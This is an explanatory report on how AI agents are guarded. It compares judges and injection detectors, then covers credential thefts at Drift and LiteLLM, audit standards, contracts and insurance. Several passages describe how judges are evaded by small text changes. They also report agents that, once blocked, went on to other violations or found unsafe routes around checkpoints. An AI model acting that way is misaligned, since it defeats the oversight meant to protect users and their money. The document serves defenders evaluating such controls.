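Suppose the same email text appears in 30 harmful cases and 70 harmless ones. A judge that reads only the text has to treat all 100 cases alike, or choose between them at random, so it will get some of them wrong. To do better, it needs other information, such as whether the sender has written before. The theorem limits the best possible judge, and a real one may perform well below that limit, so combining two judges that read the same text can still help, up to the limit.

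More information helps only if the judge uses it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and text. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and in the other it came from a tool's output. A judge that reads only the action can do no better than chance at telling them apart. With the context included, a model with 3 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher score 56% of the time (counting ties as half), and one with 7 billion did so 97% of the time.

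Newer judges also vary widely on questions of permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether judges respect authorisation, using linked pairs of cases. Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in 4 of 24 pairs, a judge called Safeguard in 20, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B in 23.

Extra context can make a judge worse. Anthropic's judge performed less well on real incidents when it was also given the agent's own messages and the tools' results. A version that saw only the tool calls had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on giving the judge the user's messages and the tool calls.

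*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released in April and revised in December, examines trojan tools. These have hidden code that does something harmful while the tool's description and results stay the same, so the text contains no evidence of the attack. The researchers planted 29 kinds of attack in tools from 139 real MCP servers and tried several detectors. The catch rates below follow from the averages they report.

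| Detector | What it reads | Trojan tools caught | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool's description | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool's description | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Ramparts | Tool's description | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Agent's trace | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | Agent's trace | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | Network traffic | 81% | 28.4% |
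| Claude Opus 5 as a judge | Network traffic | 82% | 26.5% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 99.6% | 2.2% |

The judges that read the agent's trace flagged trojans hardly more often than harmless tools. Ray's theorem predicts this result. A trojan's trace looks the same as a harmless tool's, so a more capable model would have done no better. But network traffic does contain evidence, and Yuan and colleagues trained a small model, ShieldNet, on it. ShieldNet found almost all the trojans, including most of those that used kinds of attack missing from its training data.

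ShieldNet works only if the tool runs on the customer's own machine and the attack sends something over the network. It couldn't check a tool running on a supplier's or a bank's server. In the tests, the planted code acted every time the tool was called, and Yuan and colleagues leave delayed attacks to future work. About 95% of the test cases were malicious, so a detector that flagged every tool scored 0.974 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real.

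### Calibrating a judge to a promised miss rate

A vendor may promise that its judge lets through at most 5% of violations, based on a fairly simple method called conformal risk control.

1. The vendor collects n examples of violations like those it expects in use.
2. The judge scores each of them, and the vendor sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The vendor multiplies n + 1 by 5%, rounds down, and sets the threshold at the score in that position.

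With 99 examples, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5 in 100. This bound holds regardless of how the judge works, but it is an average over all the samples the vendor might have drawn, so the chance can be higher for a particular threshold.

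With 18 examples, 19 × 5% is 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so no score is low enough and the method blocks everything. This happened to all 23 of Ray's judges at the 5% target, because each calibration sample contained only about half of the 35 violations. The promise held, but the assistant could not have sent any emails. The result reflects the shortage of examples more than the quality of the judges. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but still blocked 78% of harmless requests.

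A vendor needs more data to make a promise about a whole task than about a single step. To keep the chance of any miss in 50 steps below 5%, it can aim for a 0.1% chance of a miss at each step, but that requires at least 999 examples of violations. If it has recordings of whole tasks, it can calibrate on those instead and needs far fewer examples.

### When future violations look different

The bound holds only if future violations resemble the calibration sample. Tests of prompt-injection detectors suggest this condition is hard to meet. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, τ-bench (simulated customer service) and BIPIA (emails, tables and code). The detection figures below use thresholds that give 1% false alarms on each benchmark. The last column uses the detectors' default thresholds.

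| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 Mozilla.ai blog post, found the guardrail PIGuard effective on emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. The attacks in the final test were new to PIGuard, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. In an agent, PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a tool's reply that a password had been updated. A deployment that drops flagged replies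 would have failed that harmless task.

Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu's search of its main public training sources found no attacks from any of the three. It was trained on injections planted in documents and tool results, which resemble what an agent reads. Good detectors for agents therefore exist, at least against fixed attacks, but Liu notes that an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would lower all of these catch rates.

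Even the best of these detectors may fail on a supplier's contract. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on legal contracts with planted instructions and judged none usable. Some flagged nearly every contract, and others flagged almost none. Horizon Labs' detector had the highest AUC, but it mostly detected that someone had edited the document, not that the edit was hostile.

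Changing the model can affect detection as much as changing the document. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) derived eight fixed rules from typical sequences of actions in attacks on one model and applied them to others. The rules caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek agent but only 6% of attacks on an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. New rules derived from the Gemini attacks didn't help, because those attacks followed too many different patterns for eight rules to cover. The supplier-file rule doesn't have this weakness because it applies to the payment itself, regardless of the steps that led to it.

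### When an attacker can change what the judge reads

An attacker who writes the supplier's email controls part of the judge's input. Ray made one small, fixed change to the judges' input without changing the underlying violation. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B missed 23% of violations before the change and 80% after it. Results for the other three judges were inconclusive, and two of them, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations after the change.

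Ray also shows how this weakens a calibrated promise. If the promised limit is δ, the task has H steps and an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the new limit is

δ + H · η.

For a single decision, an increase of 20 points raises a promised 5% to 25%. Over 50 steps, an increase of one point per step is enough to raise it to 55%. A vendor can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it knows the largest increase any attacker could cause. Experiments measure only the increases from changes somebody has tried. Spending limits and checks for revoked access don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the judge's reading of a text.

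### A judge in a live agent

The tests so far score a fixed list of texts or actions, but a live agent reacts when a checkpoint blocks it. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under attack, first without a judge and then with each of two judges.

| | No judge | Judge with 7 billion parameters | Judge with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (of 949) | 45 | 30 | 4 |
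| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Blocking the same share of calls at random in each group of tasks would have left about 14 successful attacks, assuming each attack needed only one call. The judge therefore did somewhat better than random, but much of its success came from blocking so many calls. In the largest group of tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, it blocked 85% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

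The larger judge had a higher threshold and did little damage to ordinary work, but its effect on attacks may have been due to chance. The agent and both judges were small models that ran on Ray's machine. A stronger agent would complete more tasks, and a stronger judge would probably separate attacks from ordinary work much better, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current products.

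How an agent reacts to being blocked is likely to matter with any model. In a second run of 389 episodes, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the judge in place, because a blocked agent went on to do something different. Ray proves that tests on recorded actions can't rule this out, because two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them can differ after a block, with one stopping and the other attempting a new violation. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which agents also found other unsafe routes around a checkpoint.

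### Tests of commercial products

Vendors publish most of the available comparisons of commercial judges, and they tend to rank their own products first. NeuralTrust reports that its detector for attacks hidden in tools and data catches 99.8% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, it reports that its product scores 18 percentage points higher than AWS's Bedrock Guardrails and 59 points higher than Microsoft's Azure filter at matched false-positive rates.

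GuardionAI's *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* has a different winner and a different order.

| Product | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% |

AWS is well ahead of Azure in one comparison and well behind in the other, but the two comparisons use different attacks and thresholds. GuardionAI ranks products by F1 without matching their false-positive rates, so a product set to avoid false alarms, such as AWS's, looks poor. But at a false-positive rate of 16.3%, the top-ranked product would raise about 163,000 false alarms in a million harmless calls. Neither table shows which product would suit the payments assistant.

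Independent tests may improve on this. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Catherine Knowles, 2026) reports that the testing company NSS Labs published a framework for such tests in March, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft.

Some of the most favourable results for a widely used product come from Anthropic, whose judge caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened the judge in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

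Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the judge switched on. Only 0.09% succeeded with it off, though, so most of the credit belongs to the models. The same test contains better evidence for automatic review in a competitor's product. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in its Auto-review mode. (OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.)

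A less favourable test used four routine tasks, such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code's automatic mode let through 81% of the actions that the testers classed as dangerous and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Of its 253 actions, 93 never reached the judge because the product exempts some kinds of action, such as edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions the judge did review, it still let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones. The test concentrated on unclear instructions, where the judge has to guess what the user agreed to. Anthropic had already named this as the judge's main weakness.

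Other results are just as uneven. In *OSGuard* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge classified the actions of agents that operate a computer through its screen as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and was right 60.2% of the time. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) corrected only 19.9% of agents' failures, but its false-positive rate was 0.5%, so a customer could reasonably leave such a guardrail switched on.

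### When layers help

Defenders of judges reply that a judge doesn't have to be perfect if it isn't the only protection. Anthropic argues that its judge only has to make autonomous work much safer than it would be without guardrails. Liu recommends using detectors as a filter alongside other defences.

This argument is strongest when exact limits back up the judge. Suppose ten forged invoices reach the assistant in a year, and the judge misses 17% of them. If a cap limits the loss from each to 10,000 euros, the judge reduces the expected loss from at most 100,000 euros to at most 17,000. Without a cap, a single forgery that the judge misses might empty the account.

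Limiting attempts helps in a similar way. If the miss rate is 7% and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 50 times has about a 97% chance of success. If the software stops the agent after three blocks in a row, the chance falls to about 20%.

Exact rules can also reduce false alarms. If the gateway has already matched a payment to an order and an account in the supplier file, the judge may not need to review it, and so can't block it by mistake. But the exemption has to be safe, as the 93 actions that bypassed Anthropic's judge illustrate.

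A second judge improves detection only if it catches violations that the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations, and the checkpoint blocks an action if either one flags it. Only 1% of violations get past both judges if their errors are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same ones. The rate of false blocks can be as high as the sum of the two judges' rates, so the second judge may block more legitimate work without stopping any more violations.

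Ray found signs of such overlap between two judges with 32 and 70 billion parameters. On a selected set of 34 attack goals, a single change to the text got past both judges 41% of the time. Both read the same text, so the attacker had to find only one change that worked.

Errors are more likely to be independent when the layers read different inputs and an attacker can't influence both in the same way. Anthropic's product has a detector that scans tool results and a judge that never reads them. To succeed, planted text has to get past the detector and mislead the agent into an action that the judge accepts without having read the text. The supplier-file rule is even more independent, because the wording of an email can't change the list of accounts. But a judge and a rule that both rely on a tampered supplier file would fail together.

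In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers read the same commands as the judge and were less likely to catch the dangerous ones that the judge missed. They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so if their errors had been independent of the judge's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. They caught 6, so adding human review to the judge would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

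## Who vouches for the platform

Most of the controls described so far work better when more of a company's traffic goes through one platform. The platform then holds credentials and logs for all its customers, and an attacker who breaks into it may reach all of them. The platform is part of every customer's trusted computing base, yet few customers can inspect it. Two recent thefts show how far the damage can spread.

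### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI sales chat agent that Salesloft owns and sells to other companies. It needs access to its customers' other systems, which it gets through OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from at least 8 to 18 August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, who works for Google, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

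The exports included user records, sales opportunities and customer support cases. The attacker then searched this data for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. A company could lose control of its cloud servers if someone had pasted a key into a support ticket.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

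Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce had no reason to refuse them on grounds of identity.

Customers could have made the tokens stolen from Salesloft less useful, though they couldn't have prevented the theft. They could have limited each token's permissions, since a token that can only add sales leads can't export support cases. Okta, the identity company, reported that the attacker tried to use Okta's token and failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Customers could also have kept passwords out of their support records. Larsen and colleagues recommend shorter sessions, so that a stolen session expires sooner.

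### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's software and the models it uses, so it tends to run where the company keeps its keys. On 24 March 2026, two new versions appeared on PyPI, the public library Python developers install software from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained code that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server keys and the settings where developers often store other secrets, and sent what it found to an outside address.

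LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that Aqua, the company behind Trivy, had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach but hadn't revoked all the old ones at the same time. The attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

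PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. It puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week, 40 minutes would account for only 60,000 to 80,000 installs of all versions.

Automated systems install the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims is much smaller than the number of downloads. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* gives later estimates from two security companies. Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 stolen files, including 118,829 captures from automated build machines, which it tied to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK estimates that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines.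 The 434,000 figure is probably also a count of files, because it is so close to Hudson Rock's file count.

TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found them still valid, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

In this case customers could have avoided the harm. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs automatically fetched the newest version. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact versions a program may use, with a fingerprint of each. LiteLLM's official packaged image worked this way, and customers who ran it were unaffected, as were users of the company's cloud service. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown" of, for example, three days before installing a new release. Three days would have been more than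 enough here, but a cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that lets those fixes through.

Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. These customers can still limit what a thief could steal by restricting which credentials an agent's runtime can read. If the payments assistant's runtime can read the bank credential as well as the language model key, a thief may be able to make payments rather than only run up a model bill.

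### What an auditor examines

TechInformed notes that when the attack happened, LiteLLM's website described the company as certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. An auditor's job is much narrower than testing whether the gateway is secure, though a buyer might take the certifications to mean that someone had done so.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required. The company describes its own system and controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. The result is a report rather than a certificate, although vendors often call themselves "certified".

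Suppose a gateway vendor promises to remove a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks whether the vendor has a suitable procedure on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the procedure worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. The auditor might pick 15 employees who left during that period and look up when each lost access. If two kept access for a week, the report lists this as an exception, but the overall opinion can still be favourable, so a buyer has to read both.

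The buyer also has to check what the report leaves out. It may exclude the cloud company that hosts the gateway. It usually lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as revoking old credentials. Complete mediation depends partly on these controls, but the vendor's auditor doesn't check whether customers operate them.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks whether the organisation has a policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year. A vendor whose judge misses half of all attacks could still qualify if it has assessed that weakness and manages it as the standard requires.

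The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, wrote the AIUC-1 standard specifically for AI agents. The standard combines an audit of policies and controls with technical tests of the agent, including attempts to make it leak data, give false answers or make unsafe tool calls. The certificate lasts a year, and the tests must be repeated at least every quarter.

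| | Who sets the criteria | What the assessor examines | Period | Tests of agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | AICPA; the company designs its own controls | Whether the controls are suitable and in place | One date | None required |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same | Also whether the controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | None required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | How the organisation manages its AI systems | Three years, with yearly audits | None required |
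| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a private company | Policies, controls and the agent itself | One year, with quarterly tests | Yes |

Only AIUC-1 comes close to addressing whether the payments assistant would pay a forged invoice. Its tests cover a sample of attacks on the product as the vendor submitted it, so the result may not carry over if a customer connects a different model, other tools or its own policy. A platform vendor can also hold the certificate for its own agent, but that is not evidence about the agents that customers run behind its gateway.

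SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are more relevant to the thefts at Salesloft and LiteLLM, because they cover how a company protects credentials and controls changes to its software. A good SOC 2 Type II report makes carelessness in these areas less likely. But it describes a past period and relies on samples, so a company with a favourable report on 2025 can still be breached in March 2026.

### When weak vendors want the badge most

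The vendor chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who fails many clients may lose business to a more lenient one, and the customers who rely on the result aren't party to the contract. Licences, professional rules and the risk to an assessor's reputation discourage leniency.

A second problem is what economists call adverse selection. A vendor that buyers already trust gains little from a badge, while a vendor with a poor reputation, or something to hide, may gain a lot. Suppose 30% of 900 sound vendors and 60% of 100 weak ones apply for a badge, and all the sound applicants pass.

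| Weak applicants who fail | Weak vendors among those with a badge | Weak vendors among those without |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 of 324 (17%) | 46 of 676 (7%) |
| 80% | 12 of 282 (4%) | 88 of 718 (12%) |

A buyer does better to avoid vendors with the lenient assessor's badge, but the strict assessor's badge is worth looking for, even though weak vendors apply for it just as often.

Benjamin Edelman found something similar among websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, examined sites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Edelman judged the sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested whether a site offered unwanted software or sent spam to people who signed up. By this measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The difference remained when he compared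 only complex commercial sites. A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did not show this pattern.

TRUSTe certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor mainly measured spam and bad downloads, so a site could honestly pass one and fail the other. That is a fair defence of TRUSTe's procedure, but it does little for a visitor who took the seal to mean that the site was safe. In 2014, TRUSTe also settled US government charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks. The study is old and concerns consumer websites, so its percentages don't transfer to agent platforms. The comparison with BBBOnLine is more useful because it suggests that adverse selection depends on how strict the assessor is.

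The same worry arose about SOC 2 on 18 March 2026, when an anonymous account called Deepdelver accused the compliance company Delve of fraud. Delve sold software, which it promoted as AI-powered, that helped companies prepare for audits. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the company was accused of generating fraudulent audit reports and fabricating evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. Deepdelver's *Delve* also alleges that the company in effect acted as the auditor by drafting assessments and tests in advance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower claimed that the audit firms then simply approved these reports.

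Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that only independent, licensed auditors issue final reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that standard templates are normal in this business. In a second statement, Delve called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. It also offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

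The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company, but still described the accusations as allegations. Y Combinator's decision doesn't establish that they were true. Neither the anonymous posts nor Delve's denials settle whether the auditors did their own tests. Somebody would have to compare the auditors' working papers with the reports to find out.

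LiteLLM was caught up in both affairs. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported on 26 March, two days after the malicious versions appeared, that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Nothing suggests that Delve's involvement caused the theft, which came through a stolen credential, and a company with a flawless audit could have used the same scanner. But LiteLLM's customers now had reason to doubt the reports they had relied on. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia, the company's chief executive, announced a new certification with Vanta, another compliance company, and a search for independent auditors. LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report.

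RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. It is a press release from a company with an interest in the subject, and one accused firm is weak evidence about a whole industry. IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may bear the liability. A buyer can reduce this risk by finding out who the auditor is, whether it is licensed, and who introduced it to the vendor.

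### What contracts and insurance pay for

If assurance fails, the vendor's standard contract terms offer customers less recourse than they might expect from a "trust layer."

| Agreement | What the vendor promises | Most it will normally pay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Customer Agreement | The service comes "as is", with no warranty that it is free of errors or that content is secure | What the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months |
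| Microsoft Customer Agreement | Online services meet their service-level agreement, which mainly concerns availability | What the customer paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident; 5,000 dollars for free products |
| MIT License, which covers the free core of LiteLLM | Nothing | Nothing |

The AWS and Microsoft agreements also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Microsoft lifts its liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, except those involving customers' data. AWS makes customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, particularly for data breaches.

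Suppose the company pays 3,000 euros a year for its gateway and the assistant sends 8,400 euros to the thief. If nobody had written a supplier-file rule, the gateway worked as configured and the vendor probably owes nothing. If there was a rule and a software fault let the payment through, the company may have a claim, but the liability cap would limit it to 3,000 euros. A buyer who wants the failure clause from the sample guarantee, under which the vendor covers any excess over the daily cap, must get it written into the contract.

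The value of a generous clause also depends on the vendor's ability to pay. If one theft affects 700 customers and each has a valid claim for 100,000 euros, the vendor owes 70 million euros.

Insurance can cover some of what contracts leave out, though ordinary business policies are becoming less reliable. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company that assumes its general liability policy covers its agents should check whether its insurer has added these exclusions.

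A few specialists sell cover for AI failures. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. But even a system that performs as expected makes some mistakes, and the policy doesn't automatically pay for those, which leaves out many of the errors that worry customers. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, sells insurance linked to its standard and markets the insurance as cover for failures such as data leaks and false answers.

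The forged invoice may fit neither kind of policy, because the company itself lost the money and nobody is suing it. A crime policy might apply, since many cover payments that an employee is tricked into making, though often with a lower limit than for other losses. Whether tricking an agent counts depends on the policy's wording, so a company should ask its insurer before it lets an assistant pay suppliers.

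Compensation comes after the harm and covers only part of it. An insurer can replace 8,400 euros, but it can't make a supplier's leaked price list secret again. Because it pays for losses, though, it has a reason to prevent them. If AIUC certifies careless agents and then insures them, it risks its own money, whereas an auditor earns the same fee either way. This arrangement is probably the best answer so far to the incentive problem, provided the insurer keeps a substantial share of the risk. But it is new, and an insurer needs years of claims to learn which controls reduce losses.

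### Why use an intermediary at all

For most companies, building their own gateway in response to all this would be a mistake. Suppose a gateway that a small firm runs itself has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and a specialist's platform has a 1% chance (both numbers are invented). Each customer is then one-fifth as likely to have a serious breach with the specialist. But a breach at the specialist hits all its customers at once, which is a bigger problem for an insurer or a regulator than for any one buyer.

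A vendor with many customers can also learn from attacks on each of them. A single company that noticed odd exports from its Salesforce account in August 2025 couldn't tell that hundreds of others had too. Google could connect the cases, and Salesloft and Salesforce could then revoke every Salesforce token on one day. PyPI received 13 reports about the malicious LiteLLM versions. When the same attackers' campaign reached another package, telnyx, reports from a pool of trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine. But telnyx stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM, so pooling reports doesn't always speed up the response.

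The third argument is that a platform is independent of the model developer. A developer that monitors its own model has a reason to interpret ambiguous incidents favorably, and an outside platform doesn't. But the platform has its own product to protect, as Microsoft's silence about the gaps in Copilot's log illustrates. The argument also applies only where the platform really is a third party.

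These advantages are easier to enjoy if the customer can leave. After a few years on one platform, a company has its rules, agent identities, approvals and logs there, and moving them is hard even if the new product connects to all the same tools. Some companies can't accept that dependence in the first place. Nashawaty (2026), in *AI governance shifts toward provable control*, writes that regulated companies' requirements on security, audits and sovereignty can limit their use of outside control platforms. (He was interviewing executives from Traefik Labs and SUSE, who sell software that customers can run themselves.)

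### Keeping authority with the customer

*HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes the Host Governance Contract, a way to change agents without losing control of them. It separates the runtime from a host. The runtime, which can come from any provider, plans the work but can only propose actions. The host decides what may happen and keeps the official record of what happened.

An approval means different things in the products Majid compares. In DeepSeek Harness, it covers one tool call. In OpenAI's Codex, it can cover a whole category of commands for the rest of a session. In Amazon's AgentCore, the gateway's "allow" is the result of applying a written policy, so a person may not have agreed to anything. If a company copies a record marked "approved" from one product to another, permission for one payment may become permission for many.

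Unfinished work is a second difficulty. Suppose the assistant sends a genuine payment of 1,600 euros to the printing firm, the connection fails before the bank replies, and the company switches to another provider's agent that afternoon. The new agent finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. The sequence would be different under HGC.

1. Someone approves the payment. As in Liu's permission design, the approval covers only that exact request.
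2. Just before sending, the host checks again that the assistant still has authority. It then permanently uses up its one right to send this payment, and records this before anything leaves.
3. The connection fails. The host records the result as unknown, since a missing reply doesn't prove that the payment failed, and puts a hold on any action that might duplicate it.
4. When the company switches providers, the host first prevents the old runtime from sending anything more. The new runtime inherits the hold.
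5. The new agent proposes to pay the same invoice under a new reference number. The host holds that too.
6. An authorised query to the bank finds the first payment. The host records the evidence and drops the second one.

The design risks leaving a payment unfinished to avoid sending it twice. If the host crashes after step 2 but before the payment leaves, it won't retry the payment automatically, and somebody has to find out what happened. By default, the hold blocks every other controlled action in the same run, so a missing confirmation from the printing firm could delay payment to the packaging supplier. The company can narrow the hold only if the host can reliably check which payments might conflict.

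Majid makes the guarantee conditional on complete mediation and on records that survive a crash and that nobody can alter or roll back. Even then, the bank might process one request twice, and two unrelated runs might each pay the same invoice. The paper only sketches its arguments for the design's safety properties. It proposes 13 tests that an implementation should pass, but nobody has reported results from an implementation yet. It also leaves open how several hosts would coordinate when agents pass work to each other.

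For lock-in, the more serious limitation is that the host can itself be a vendor's platform. A company that uses Agent 365 or AgentCore as its host can change agents freely, but it depends more than ever on that platform, which holds all its approvals and open payments. HGC keeps authority with the customer only if the customer runs the host or can move the records to another host that interprets them the same way. AWS's Cedar language is open-source, which makes the rules easier to move, but rules written for AgentCore refer to its own names for tools and gateways and would need rewriting.

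A firm that runs its own host also gives up some of the specialist's advantages. A bank may have the staff to do it. For a firm with forty suppliers and one person in IT, renting the host is probably safer, as long as the firm keeps its own copy of the supplier file, sets a payment limit at its bank, and regularly exports the log and a list of payments whose outcome is still unknown.

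## How to test a vendor's claims

A firm renting a platform has to start from the vendor's sales material, which is mostly short claims such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections". The firm can check such a claim in five steps.

1. Rewrite the claim as a guarantee with five parts: the property, the actions it covers, the assumptions, the evidence, and what happens after a failure. Leave a part blank if the vendor hasn't supplied it.
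2. List the premises that the vendor hasn't mentioned, and note who controls each one.
3. Ask for evidence that matches the claim. A percentage needs test data, while "never" needs an argument that covers every possible request.
4. Run a test on the company's own system, with the settings it will use in production.
5. Write down what could still go wrong, and decide whether to accept it, limit the loss in some other way, or keep the agent away from that task.

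Rewriting a claim with blanks for the missing details can reveal a lot, because a vendor that has done the tests can fill them in quickly. The claim about prompt injections might become: "The filter flags 99% of the instructions planted in our test emails, at a setting that also flags __% of ordinary emails. The customer's runtime has to drop whatever the filter flags. If the filter is unavailable, the runtime __."

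The table applies the procedure to five typical claims.

| Claim | Unstated premises | Evidence to ask for | Test | What remains the customer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
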